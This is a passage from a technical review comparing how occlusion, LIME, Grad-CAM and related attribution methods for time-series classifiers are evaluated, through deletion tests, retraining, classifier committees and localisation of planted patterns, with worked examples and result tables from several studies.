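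Šimić and colleagues give the early deletions more weight, because these involve the steps that the map ranks highest and lowest. Written in the same symbols, their decaying degradation score is

$$D=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m}(m-i+1)^3\,(L_i-M_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{m}(m-i+1)^3}$$

With four deletions, the weights are 64%, 27%, 8% and 1%. Suppose two maps explain the same recording, which has a probability of 1 before any deletion:

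| Number of deletions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| First map, most relevant first | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| First map, least relevant first | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Gap for the first map | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Second map, most relevant first | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Second map, least relevant first | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Gap for the second map | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

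Both maps have a plain degradation score of 0.3. The weighted score is 0.51 for the first and 0.09 for the second, because the first map ranks a decisive region highest.

A method may do well on some recordings and badly on others, and an average hides this. Šimić and colleagues therefore also calculate $C$, the share of recordings with a positive $D$ minus the share with a negative one. Their consistency-magnitude index is the harmonic mean of $C$ and the average $\bar D$:

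$$CMI=\frac{2}{1/|\bar D|+1/|C|}$$

If $\bar D$ and $C$ have opposite signs, the index is 0. Suppose the first method averages 0.51 over ten recordings, with positive scores on nine and a negative score on one. Then $C$ is 0.8 and the index is 0.62. If the second method averages 0.09 but has positive scores on all ten, $C$ is 1 and the index is 0.17. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers, so a method can't get a high index from tiny effects in the right direction.

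Because the index uses absolute values, a method that ranks the steps backwards on every recording can get the same index as one that ranks them correctly. Anyone who reports the index should therefore also report the sign of $\bar D$.

### Five kinds of network and 23 fills

Šimić and colleagues used this index to compare 12 methods, one of which assigned relevance at random as a control. They chose five single-channel datasets: the engine recordings FordA and FordB, two sets of fetal ECGs, and Wafer, in which one class consists of rare anomalies. On each dataset they trained five networks of each of five kinds: two convolutional networks (ResNet and Inception), a plain network of dense layers, a recurrent network and a transformer. They deleted regions of either 2.5% or 10% of the signal, tried 23 fills, and stopped when half the signal was gone. They count 27,600 runs over the test signals.

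Šimić and colleagues don't list occlusion by name, but they tested feature ablation, which is nearly the same method. It replaces one feature or group of features with a fill value and records how much the output changes. They used Captum's default settings, which treat each reading as a separate feature and fill it with zero, so their test was equivalent to occlusion with a width of 1.

For one ResNet on FordA, they report the index for every method with 2.5% regions and a fill that repeats the last reading before the region. Feature ablation scored 0.451, Grad-CAM 0.311, the random map 0.009 and LIME 0.000. The difference between LIME and the random map means little this close to zero, and the index is exactly zero whenever $\bar D$ and $C$ differ in sign. Average ranks over many settings are more informative. The next table gives them for the 12 methods across both kinds of convolutional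 network, both region sizes and all the fills, where 1 is the best possible rank.

| Dataset | Feature ablation | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | LIME | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | 1.0 | 1.75 | 3.0 | 8.5 | 12.0 |
| FordB | 2.0 | 2.25 | 2.75 | 8.5 | 10.75 |
| Fetal ECG, first set | 1.25 | 1.5 | 3.75 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| Fetal ECG, second set | 1.25 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 10.0 | 11.5 |
| Wafer | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.25 | 7.75 | 12.0 |

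Grad-CAM performs almost as well as feature ablation on every dataset, although it needs one forward pass instead of hundreds. LIME ranks low, but always above the random map.

Šimić and colleagues also ranked the ten methods that work on all five kinds of network, a group that excludes Grad-CAM. LIME's average rank ranged from 5.4 to 7.8 across the five kinds, and the random map's from 9.5 to 10. Feature ablation came first on every kind except the plain dense network, where its average rank was 3.0. DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activity with its activity on a reference input, averaged 2.2 there.

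They advise against using LIME on networks that classify raw time series. That seems too sweeping, because they ran LIME with Captum's defaults too. With those settings, at most 25 of FordA's 500 steps normally get any relevance. The deletion test divides the signal into 40 regions, so at least 15 of them tie at zero and their order is arbitrary. They also ran the network about 500 times per recording for feature ablation, but only 25 times for LIME. The study shows that LIME's default settings are bad for time series, but it doesn't show how well LIME would do with 20 or 30 segments and 1,000 masks.

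With the larger regions, Grad-CAM overtook feature ablation and ranked first on the convolutional networks. Šimić and colleagues suspect that its blurrier maps suit large regions better. Feature ablation may also be at a disadvantage because the test ranks a region of 50 steps by averaging 50 separate single-step drops. These can be very different from the drop when all 50 steps are removed at once, as the hand-worked example with the three-step pulse showed.

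The fill also mattered a great deal. For the same ResNet on FordA, the highest index for any method was 0.451 with the repeated reading, 0.401 with zeros, 0.230 with random noise, and 0.000 with a fill 100 times the signal's most extreme reading. For an untrained network, the index never exceeded 0.006 with any fill, which is a useful check that maps don't score highly when there is nothing to find.

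No fill was best everywhere. On the first set of fetal ECGs, filling the gap with a copy of the readings just before it gave the highest scores for ResNet, while zeros gave the highest scores for Inception, even though both networks classified about 95% of the test signals correctly. Šimić and colleagues conclude that the best fill depends on what a network has learned as well as on the data. If so, even an excellent generative model of the signals might not supply the right fill. On average, zeros, the signal's mean and a filter that replaces each reading with the local change in slope did best. Two smoothing fills were among the worst, presumably because they remove noise but leave the signal's trend.

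To combine the results, Šimić and colleagues rank the methods separately for each fill and then average the ranks, weighting each fill by the square of the highest index any method reached with it. In their toy example, the best index is 0.049 with noise and 0.451 with the mean, so the mean counts about 84 times as much. Feature ablation ranks first with noise but third with the mean, so it ends up third overall. The weighting keeps a useless fill from deciding the ranking, but it also gives extra weight to any fill that happens to suit one method.

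### Single steps or a whole stretch

In Šimić and colleagues' study, Grad-CAM gained from larger regions. An earlier study, *Don't Get Me Wrong* (Löffler, Lai and colleagues, 2022), seems to have found the opposite. It tested nine methods, including LIME and Grad-CAM but not occlusion, on two kinds of convolutional network and six datasets, using two versions of the deletion test. The first version deletes the most relevant readings individually, wherever they are, up to 20% of the signal. The second deletes one connected stretch around the most relevant reading. Grad-CAM and the closely related guided Grad-CAM did best in the first version but comparatively poorly in the second.

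The two studies don't really conflict, because Löffler and colleagues' second version deletes only one stretch, while Šimić and colleagues keep deleting regions until half the signal is gone. If a recording has two pulses and either is enough for the decision, deleting one stretch doesn't change the decision, however well the map ranks the pulses. Löffler and colleagues doubt that the evidence in many time series lies in a single stretch. Scores in their second version were especially low on FordA and on NATOPS, a dataset of body movements.

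The first version may also make Grad-CAM look better than it is. Grad-CAM's maps are smooth, so the 20% of readings they mark as most relevant tend to form a few connected stretches, and the test then removes whole patterns. In a noisier map, the top readings are scattered over the signal, and the network may still recognise the pattern from the readings left between them.

LIME was about average in the single-reading version. It did better on a network trained on FordB, which Löffler and colleagues use to illustrate their recommendations. Only LIME and the plain gradient passed all the recommended checks on that network. The researchers had grouped neighbouring readings into segments and used 1,000 masks, so this result supports the idea that the default settings caused much of LIME's failure in the later study. However, this is only one network, and a random map still scored 0.57 on deletion.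 Löffler and colleagues consider that relatively high and take it as a sign that the other methods' scores aren't entirely reliable.

They also ran three checks that don't involve deletion. The first replaces the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and measures how much the map changes. A map that stays the same can't reflect what the network has learned. LIME consistently did well on this check, while guided Grad-CAM often produced similar maps with the trained and the random weights. But a random map also does well, since two random maps never look alike, so LIME's sampling noise could explain part of its good score.

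The second check adds slight noise to the signal. Grad-CAM's maps stayed relatively stable. LIME's did not, which agrees with the sensitivity scores Mercier and colleagues reported for it.

The third compares the map for the most likely class with the map for the least likely one. Grad-CAM's two maps differed more than those of any other method. As Löffler and colleagues point out, this is a good sign only if the maps are also faithful, because a method can produce two very different maps that are both wrong.

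Löffler and colleagues' most awkward finding for the deletion test is that a network's score depends on how it was trained. They trained networks with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and with penalties on large weights. On FordA, many of these networks were within 1% of each other in accuracy, yet their deletion scores differed strongly. Mild dropout gave higher scores than the penalties when the test deleted single readings, while the penalties tended to help when it deleted a stretch of readings. They had predicted this, because dropout should make a network rely on many readings and some penalties should make it rely on a few. A deletion score therefore partly measures how widely the evidence is spread, so comparing two methods' scores makes sense only on the same network.

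### When one class needs no evidence

The test also fails on some recordings that the engine network classifies as "no knock". The network gives a silent recording a probability of 0.12 for "knock", and therefore 0.88 for "no knock". It gives the same probabilities to a recording that contains only a few small bumps, each too weak to activate the filter. Replacing any of that recording's readings with zeros leaves the "no knock" probability at 0.88, so both curves are flat, every map scores zero, and the test can't distinguish a good map from a bad one.

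Baer and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. They tested occlusion and four gradient methods, but not LIME or Grad-CAM, with two kinds of convolutional network on four datasets. On FordB, occlusion's scores for one class varied widely and were mostly positive. For the other class they clustered around zero, whichever fill they used. This is probably because the network associates the fill itself with that class, so deleting evidence pushes the prediction further towards it.

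To make such differences visible, they subtract a penalty from the average score. With two classes, it is half the difference between the class averages:

$$DS_{\text{adj}}=\overline{DS}-\tfrac12\,\big|\overline{DS}_1-\overline{DS}_0\big|$$

When the classes are equally large, the adjusted score equals the lower of the two class averages. If one class averages 1 and the other 0, the overall average is 0.5, but the adjusted score is 0. For occlusion with the Inception network on FordB and a zero fill, the adjustment lowered the score from 0.103 to 0.015. Baer and colleagues had drawn equal numbers from both classes, so one class averaged 0.015 and the other must have averaged about 0.19.

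The average therefore depends on the mix of classes. If 90% of the recordings came from the first class, the same maps would average about 0.03, and if 90% came from the second, they would average about 0.17. The adjustment made less difference on ElectricDevices, which has seven classes, where it changed the score for occlusion on ResNet with zeros from 0.271 to 0.226. Baer and colleagues warn that averaging over many pairs of classes may hide some of the effect.

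The fills with the best average scores often had the largest differences between classes, so choosing the fill with the highest average can make the problem worse. A different constant sometimes helped a little. On FordB with Inception, for example, a fill of 0.5 raised occlusion's adjusted score from 0.015 to 0.039.

This may also explain a result that Baer and colleagues note from an earlier benchmark. Schlegel and colleagues tried 16 fills, and in most datasets none of them changed the predicted class of more than about 60% of the samples. Šimić and colleagues also saw class differences on FordA. Their ResNet needed fewer time steps to recognise an engine with a symptom than one without, so its curve fell faster for engines with a symptom. It would be better if studies reported deletion scores separately for each class.

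### Does the test favour occlusion?

Occlusion and the deletion test both replace part of a signal and record the fall in the score. Löffler and colleagues warn that such tests favour the methods that resemble them. If feature ablation ranks first in a deletion test, that may show only that one deletion procedure predicts the results of another.

The charge is partly right. When occlusion and the test use the same regions, fill and output, the region that occlusion ranks highest is by definition the one that lowers the score most if deleted first, and the region it ranks lowest is the one that lowers the score least. No other map can therefore beat occlusion at the first deletion, or at any later deletion if the score is additive.

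The weighted score increases this advantage. With regions of 10%, Šimić and colleagues make five deletions, and the first counts for 56% of $D$. With regions of 2.5%, they make 20 deletions, and the first counts for 18%.

Occlusion can still fail the test when the score isn't additive, because it removes one region at a time, while later deletions in the test remove several together. Take the network that uses the stronger of two pulses, and suppose the signal is cut into eight segments, two of which contain a pulse. Occlusion gives all eight segments a relevance of zero, so their order is random. After four deletions, there is only a 3 in 14 chance that both pulses are gone. LIME and Grad-CAM mark both pulses, so when segments are deleted in their order, the network's predicted probability drops sharply at the second deletion.

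In Šimić and colleagues' study, the method and the test also overlapped only partly. Feature ablation replaced single readings with zeros, while the test replaced whole regions, using 23 different fills. Besides losing to DeepLIFT on the dense networks and to Grad-CAM with large regions, feature ablation lost on a three-channel dataset of arm movements that includes epileptic seizures, where multiplying the signal by its gradient came first. Grad-CAM's high ranks are also hard to attribute to circularity, since it doesn't delete anything. Feature ablation probably still had some advantage, because zero was one of the fills that counted most in the ranking.

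Šimić and colleagues use several fills, which makes it less likely that a method scores well just because it uses the same fill as the test. But the test still resembles occlusion, because both delete parts of the series whatever the fill. Other researchers have changed the classifier instead.

In *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022) trained their networks on signals with blocks of noise in random places. Each block was one to seven readings long, and the noise covered up to 80% of the signal. The test then replaced the highlighted readings with the same kind of noise, so unfamiliar input could no longer explain a fall in the score. This deals with unrealistic inputs but not with circularity, and it can't help with a classifier already in use.

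They did not test occlusion, LIME or Grad-CAM, but their results are still informative about LIME. Kernel SHAP, a close relative of LIME, did worse than a random order in four of nine combinations of network and dataset. Shapley value sampling, which estimates the same quantity in a different way and with much more computation, came first in eight of the nine, once in a tie. They tested both methods on the same networks with the same fill, so Kernel SHAP's problem was probably its estimate, and too few masks would be an obvious cause. LIME may have the same problem.

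### Retraining and committees of other classifiers

Another way to avoid testing a network on unfamiliar inputs is to train a new one on signals with the same time steps removed. *TimeSliver* uses this test to compare a new self-explaining network with a dozen other methods. It keeps only the readings that a map ranks highest, sets all others to zero in both the training and the test data, and trains a new classifier. It repeats this, keeping more readings each time, and measures the area under the accuracy curve. It averages the results over four kinds of network so that they depend less on any one design.

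The next table gives the area for the first 20% of readings. The maximum possible area is 20. The three datasets contain animal sounds, sleep EEGs and the FordA engine recordings.

| Method | Animal sounds | Sleep EEG | FordA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 9.06 | 9.33 | 8.89 |
| LIME | 9.54 | 10.55 | – |
| LIMESegment | – | – | 10.57 |
| Grad-CAM | 10.05 | 10.70 | 11.07 |
| Integrated gradients | 8.34 | 14.24 | 14.76 |
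| The new network's own scores | 11.35 | 14.52 | 14.99 |

LIMESegment ran only on FordA because it can't handle several channels or very long series. The table omits LIME's result on FordA because its published figures are identical to those for Kernel SHAP on the EEGs, which looks like a copying error.

Grad-CAM narrowly beats LIME and LIMESegment, and all three beat a random order. More surprisingly, integrated gradients did far better than Grad-CAM on FordA here but worse in Šimić and colleagues' test. Their test measures how much worse an existing network performs when readings are removed, while retraining measures how much a new network can learn from the readings that remain. The new network may even learn something from the positions of the zeros, if a map keeps different positions for different classes.

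Turbé and colleagues reject retraining because a network trained on altered data may rely on different time steps from the original one. Its accuracy therefore reflects the dataset more than the network that the map was meant to explain. If a recording contains two pulses that identify the class equally well and the original network uses only the first, a map that marks only the second would be unfaithful, but a new network could still learn the class from that pulse.

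*TimeSliver* also tests the maps without retraining, by deleting the 2% of readings with the most negative relevance. This should raise the logit. On the EEGs, the logit rose by an average of 0.04 for Grad-CAM and 0.05 for LIME. The spread across results was about 0.1 for both, so these increases are weak evidence that either method can find the readings that count against a class.

In *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification*, Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2024) present AMEE, a framework that trains several other accurate classifiers of different kinds on the intact training signals. In the test signals, it then deletes the steps that a map ranks highest and measures how much accuracy each classifier loses. It fills the deleted steps in four ways, using a constant mean or random noise, each calculated either for the whole dataset or separately for each time step. AMEE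 averages the losses over classifiers and fills, then rescales them so that the worst map gets 0 and the best gets 1. In the sample ranking that introduces the framework, LIME scored 0.56 on ROCKET, a fast non-neural classifier. A random map scored 0 and a map of the known correct answer scored 1.

Using a committee of classifiers makes the test less circular, because occlusion is guaranteed to win at the first deletion only on the classifier it explained. Another classifier may not use the same region. But a committee, like retraining, also changes what the test measures. If a classifier relies on an artefact that the others ignore, deleting the artefact doesn't reduce their accuracy, and AMEE gives a low score to a perfectly faithful map. AMEE's ranking is therefore more useful for finding out which parts of the signals distinguish the classes than for finding out what one particular network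 did.

### Deleting only the disputed steps

When two maps disagree, most of the steps removed in a full deletion test don't help to decide between them, because removing steps that both maps rank highly lowers the score for both. *Beyond Sufficiency* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares maps only on the positions where they differ. It takes the top 25% of positions from each map and separates them into those found only in the first set, only in the second, and in both. It then replaces each group separately with random values that follow the mean and spread of the training data, and measures how much the probability of the correct class changes. The two disputed groups are the same size because the same number of positions is taken from each map, so neither map gains from marking more of the signal.

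Ma and colleagues used this procedure to compare their own method, TimePNS, with two earlier methods, TimeX and TimeX++, on three real datasets. Among recordings that the network classified confidently, the positions that only TimePNS had selected did better in five of six comparisons. However, TimePNS had an advantage because part of its training rewards it for finding evidence whose removal lowers the probability. They did not test occlusion, LIME or Grad-CAM, but the procedure would work for any pair of them.

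TimePNS was designed around the difference between evidence that is sufficient for a prediction and evidence that is necessary for it. In one recording from the epilepsy dataset, TimeX, TimeX++ and TimePNS each selected half of the positions, and each selection was enough to preserve the prediction. But TimeX's selection wasn't necessary, since deleting it lowered the network's confidence by only 0.001. Deleting the TimeX++ and TimePNS selections lowered it by 0.514 and 0.740, respectively.

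Redundancy can make this test misleading too. Suppose one map marks only the first of two pulses and another marks only the second, and the network needs just one of them. Deleting either disputed group leaves the score unchanged, so both maps seem wrong. Deleting both makes the score collapse, which shows that each map marked half of the evidence. Steps that both maps select can hide the effect in the same way, so it makes sense to delete each disputed group twice, once with the shared steps in place and once with them removed.

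## Testing the maps on patterns whose place is known

Unlike deletion tests, which compare a map with the network's behaviour, a second kind of test compares it with the signal. Researchers insert a class-defining pattern into synthetic signals at a place they choose, train a network to tell the classes apart, and check whether the maps mark that place. Scoring a map this way requires no deletion, so the result depends on a fill value only if the method that produced the map uses one.

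The test assumes that if the planted pattern is the only thing that separates the classes, and the network classifies accurately, then the network probably relies on the pattern. Baer (2026) states this assumption in *xaitimesynth*, a paper on software for building such signals. The assumption may well be true, but we still wouldn't know how much of the pattern the network needs.

### Scoring a map

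Most scores measure how well the map's ranking of time steps picks out the pattern. As steps are selected from most to least relevant, precision is the share of the selected steps that lie inside the pattern, and recall is the share of the pattern's steps selected so far. The area under the curve of precision against recall is 1 if the map ranks every step of the pattern above every other step.

A random map has an area roughly equal to the share of the signal that the pattern fills, so longer patterns give higher scores for free. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* corrects for this with

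$$A'=\frac{A-q}{1-q}$$

where $A$ is the area and $q$ is the pattern's share of the signal. A random map now scores about 0, a perfect one scores 1, and a negative score is worse than chance. An area of 0.6 becomes 0.5 if the pattern fills a fifth of the signal, but only 0.33 if it fills two fifths.

To see what raises the score, consider a signal of 20 steps with a raised plateau at steps 7 to 14, and a network that uses only steps 7 and 14. A sharp map gives these two steps a relevance of 5 and all other steps random values below 0.01. A smooth map is a hump over steps 5 to 16 with the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. After steps 7 and 14, the sharp map ranks the remaining steps at random, so about one in three of the steps selected next lies on the plateau.

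| Pattern steps found | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps selected, sharp map | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 | 17 | 20 |
| Precision, sharp map | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The first eight steps selected from the smooth map all lie on the plateau, so its precision stays at 1 throughout. The average of a map's eight precisions approximates the area well. It is 0.60 for the sharp map (0.33 after correction) and 1 for the smooth map. The smooth map gets a perfect score although it peaks in the middle of the plateau, a part the network ignores. Spilling over the edges doesn't lower its score either, because the four steps outside the plateau rank below the eight inside.

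Baer's software offers several other measures, and they don't all agree on these two maps. The table also includes the Jaccard similarity, which Chen and colleagues used for voltage disturbances.

| Measure | What it counts | Sharp map | Smooth map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected area | Ranking of pattern steps above the rest | 0.33 | 1 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | Share of the top 8 steps inside the pattern | 0.50 | 1 |
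| Jaccard similarity | Overlap of the top 8 steps with the pattern | 0.33 | 1 |
| Relevance mass accuracy | Share of all relevance inside the pattern | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Pointing game | Whether the highest step is inside the pattern | Yes | Yes |

Only relevance mass accuracy scores the sharp map higher. But a map that marks only one step of the pattern scores 1 even if the network used the whole pattern. The metric also makes little sense for signed maps, because positive and negative relevance can cancel in the total, so occlusion and LIME maps would need their signs removed before scoring.

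### Two tests that favour opposite classes

Baer and colleagues used the corrected area to test whether planted patterns and deletion lead to the same conclusions. Their signals had 150 steps of random noise, to which they added one of four shapes at a random position: a level shift (a plateau), a smooth pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. Both classes contained the same shape, but in four datasets it was twice as high in one class as in the other, and in the remaining four it was twice as long (60 steps instead of 30).

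They trained a ResNet and an InceptionTime network on 1,000 signals from each dataset. The networks classified at least 90% of the 300 test signals correctly, except for InceptionTime on pulses of different heights, where its accuracy was 72%. They tested the plain gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion as explanation methods, but not LIME or Grad-CAM.

Averaged over methods and networks, localisation was better for the class with the higher or longer pattern in seven of the eight datasets. In two of those seven, that class's localisation score was more than double the other's. The degradation score from the deletion test was better for the class with the lower or shorter pattern in six of the eight. For individual signals, the rank correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and class, so how well a map covered the pattern barely predicted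 how it would do in the deletion test.

The deletion test removed as many steps as the pattern had. In the datasets that varied length, it therefore removed 30 steps from one class and 60 from the other, which may have contributed to the reversal. But the reversal also appeared in datasets that varied only height, where both classes lost 60 steps.

The next table gives the corrected area for occlusion alone.

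| Shape and what differs between classes | ResNet, lower or shorter | ResNet, higher or longer | InceptionTime, lower or shorter | InceptionTime, higher or longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level shift, height | −0.03 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Pulse, height | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Sine wave, height | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Trend, height | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Level shift, length | 0.10 | −0.04 | 0.03 | −0.18 |
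| Pulse, length | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Sine wave, length | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Trend, length | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Occlusion's weakness comes mostly from level shifts, on which it averages 0.00, compared with 0.16 for integrated gradients and 0.23 for the plain gradient. On the other three shapes, the methods' averages are close, at 0.29, 0.31 and 0.32.

A classifier's accuracy does not predict these scores. On level shifts of different lengths, InceptionTime classified every test signal correctly, but occlusion scored −0.18 for one class. On pulses of different heights, the same kind of network misclassified more than a quarter of the signals, yet occlusion scored 0.43 and 0.60.

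Baer and colleagues suggest that the maps of level shifts highlight the points where the signal changes, not the plateau between them. This fits the low scores, because a map that ranked only the first and last steps of a plateau highly, and all other steps at random, would score about 0.10 for a 30-step plateau and 0.07 for a 60-step one.

It doesn't explain a score of −0.18, though, which requires the inside of the plateau to rank *below* the background noise. Occlusion can produce such a ranking, as it did for the middle of the three-step pulse in the hand-worked example. If all 58 inner steps of a 60-step plateau ranked below the background, the score would be −0.22.

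Another possible cause is that the test assumes only the pattern separates the classes, which may be false. The networks received standardised signals, and a plateau raises the mean of its signal. If each signal is standardised separately, the background ends up at about −0.31 in a signal with a 30-step plateau of height 2, and at about −0.57 if the plateau has 60 steps. A network could then tell the classes apart from the background alone, by averaging over its 90 or more steps. A map that marked the background would be faithful and still score below chance.

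### The right moment or the right channel

In recordings with several channels, a map can highlight the right time in the wrong channel. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues tested this in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), using signals with 50 channels and 50 time steps. In many of their datasets, the pattern was a block spanning some of the channels and time steps, with values raised by 1 in one class and lowered by 1 in the other. They compared ten methods, including occlusion but not LIME or Grad-CAM, on recurrent, convolutional and transformer networks.

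The maps generally marked the right time steps, but within those steps they marked nearly every channel, so recall over channels was very high and precision very low. The type of network affected the results more than the choice of method did. Ismail and colleagues couldn't explain why the maps marked channels outside the pattern.

They also ran a deletion test with an almost ideal fill. Because they had generated the signals themselves, they could replace the marked values with new ones from the original distribution, which kept the altered signals realistic. Even so, the methods whose deletions made accuracy fall fastest usually had the lowest precision and recall. The disagreement that Baer and colleagues found is therefore unlikely to be caused only by unfamiliar inputs.

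Ismail and colleagues propose a remedy that amounts to occlusion applied to the map. They mask one time step in all channels and measure how much the whole map changes. For steps where it changes a lot, they then mask one channel at a time and measure the change again. The product of the two changes is the new relevance. With the plain gradient on a convolutional network, this raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 for a block in a fixed place and from 0.225 to 0.335 for one that moved. The procedure requires a new map for every masked step and channel, which would be very slow for a method like LIME.

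Grad-CAM has the opposite problem, at least on simulated EEGs. In *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023) tested it and 11 other methods that pass information backwards through the network, but not occlusion or LIME. Each signal lasted one second, with 250 readings in each of 62 channels, and contained a simulated brain response mixed with different amounts of noise.

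In the timing test, the response was a bump about 50 or 100 milliseconds wide. DeepLIFT had the highest relevance mass accuracy of the 12 methods. Grad-CAM had the second-lowest, and its variant Grad-CAM++ had the lowest.

Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal blame the stretching of coarse feature maps, and the network's structure supports their explanation. It halves the time axis four times, so neighbouring cells in its last layers are 16 readings (64 milliseconds) apart, which is more than the width of the narrower bump.

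But resolution may not be the only cause. The network ends in dense layers, whose weights Grad-CAM averages over time, and one class had its bump near the start of the recording while another had a similar bump near the end. A comparison with HiResCAM, which doesn't average over time, would have been useful. Grad-CAM also did poorly in a test with bursts of 400 to 600 milliseconds, where coarse cells should matter much less.

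Grad-CAM was among the best methods at showing which channels carried the response. In this test, the response came from either the left or the right half of the brain, and the study compared each map with the response's true distribution over the scalp. But Grad-CAM's accuracy fell faster than other methods' when the noise was heavy. It could distinguish the channels only because this network combines them in its final convolution, whereas many EEG networks combine them near the start.

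### Covering the pattern or marking what mattered

Ismail and colleagues object to all such scores, including their own, because a model might not need every informative value to make its prediction. Baer and colleagues concede that this applies to their score, which assumes that a good map covers the entire pattern. Such a score favors a coarse map, which covers the pattern along with some steps that don't matter. A sharper map may mark only what the network needed and lose points for the rest of the pattern.

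Some planted patterns make this less likely. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) describes a task, inspired by one from Turbé and colleagues, in which each signal contains two 100-step blocks of fast waves. The class depends on whether their frequencies add up to more than 60, so a network usually has to use both blocks. It still doesn't need all 100 steps of either, because a few cycles are enough to estimate a frequency.

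Early, Cheung and colleagues (2023) scored the same maps on both deletion and localisation in *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning*, which makes the paper the best place to see the trade-off in trained networks. Their method, MILLET, changes the end of a network so that it makes a prediction for each time step and then averages them. The per-step predictions serve as the map.

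MILLET was tested on simulated web traffic with 1,008 steps per signal and nine kinds of planted disturbance. In one of these, called Cutoff, traffic drops to almost nothing for a stretch. On signals with a Cutoff, MILLET's map mainly marked the start and end of the drop, much like the sharp map in the plateau example.

The deletion score is the average fall in the network's score when the most relevant steps go first, minus the same average for a random order. The localisation score looks at the top $n$ steps of the map, where $n$ is the number of steps in the pattern, and gives more credit for hits near the top:

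$$\text{NDCG}=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_j/\log_2(j+1)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} 1/\log_2(j+1)}$$

Here $h_j$ is 1 if the step ranked $j$ lies in the pattern and 0 if it doesn't. For a pattern of three steps, hits at ranks 1 and 3 give 1.5/2.13 = 0.70.

Early and colleagues compared MILLET with class activation mapping (CAM) and SHAP, a method related to LIME. The networks they explained with CAM end in average pooling, so Grad-CAM would give the same maps, except that it would scale them differently and remove negative values.

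| Network | CAM, deletion | CAM, localisation | SHAP, deletion | SHAP, localisation | MILLET, deletion | MILLET, localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully convolutional | 12.8 | 0.532 | 2.0 | 0.283 | 14.5 | 0.540 |
| ResNet | 21.0 | 0.582 | 0.0 | 0.257 | 24.9 | 0.591 |
| InceptionTime | 12.5 | 0.707 | −4.0 | 0.259 | 13.2 | 0.704 |

On InceptionTime, MILLET beats CAM on deletion but not on localisation. Early and colleagues attribute this to MILLET's sparse maps, which do well when steps are deleted but miss the middle of a pattern such as Cutoff. This is plausible, but a difference of 0.003 is weak evidence for it. The table also shows only the best of four MILLET versions for each score. The version that produced the Cutoff map scored 11.1 on deletion and 0.694 on localisation with InceptionTime, both worse than CAM.

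SHAP's results are poor. With 500 samples for 1,008 separate steps, it has the same shortage of samples as LIME at its default settings. Its localisation score is still better than chance, which is around 0.14 on these patterns. Yet on InceptionTime its deletion score is well below that of a random order, so the same maps were worse than chance at finding what the network depended on.

Of these researchers, only Chen and colleagues scored all three methods against known locations. Occlusion, with its wide window, covered the voltage swells far better than Grad-CAM did. They also found that averaging the occlusion maps from several networks located disturbances better than using the map from one network, but the gain depended on the type of disturbance. Averaging may simply fill in parts of the pattern that one network does not use. If so, the averaged map covers more of the pattern but describes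 each network less well.

Whether a map should cover the whole pattern depends on its use. *Few Labels are all you need* (2025) uses class activation maps to find when an appliance is running in a household's electricity readings. A map that marks only the moment the washing machine switches on fails at this task, even if the classifier needed nothing else. Someone checking the classifier should prefer that map in such a case. Researchers can serve both uses by reporting precision and recall separately. A sharp, faithful map should have high precision and low recall, while a wrong map should have low precision as well.

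### Distractors and shortcuts

Planted signals can also include things a map should *not* mark. In *AnchorMoE*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2026) built four datasets with 128 steps, four channels and three classes, using shapes of 16 steps as the patterns. Two datasets also contained distractors, which were just as eye-catching but unrelated to the class. The other two had no distractors, but the last channel was shifted slightly up or down depending on the class, and the scoring did not count this shift as part of the pattern.

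AnchorMoE is a network that splits the signal into patches and adds up a contribution from each, so its map comes directly from its calculation. The study didn't test occlusion, LIME or Grad-CAM. The closest methods it did test are DynaMask and FIT, which alter parts of the signal as occlusion does, and DeepSHAP, which estimates Shapley values as some methods related to LIME do. The plain gradient is only distantly related to Grad-CAM.

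Xie and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve without correcting for the length of the pattern. A random map scored 0.20 with one planted shape but 0.39 with two, so the raw scores aren't comparable between datasets. The table gives corrected scores, with the random map's score as the baseline.

| Dataset | Gradient | DynaMask | FIT | DeepSHAP | AnchorMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
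| One shape, shifted channel | −0.06 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Two shapes, shifted channel | −0.12 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Two shapes, one distractor | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Two shapes, three distractors | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

The correction changes the comparison in the first two rows. FIT's raw score rises from 0.353 to 0.510 when there are two shapes instead of one, but nearly all of the increase comes from the longer pattern. AnchorMoE's raw score also rises, from 0.584 to 0.643, but its corrected score falls.

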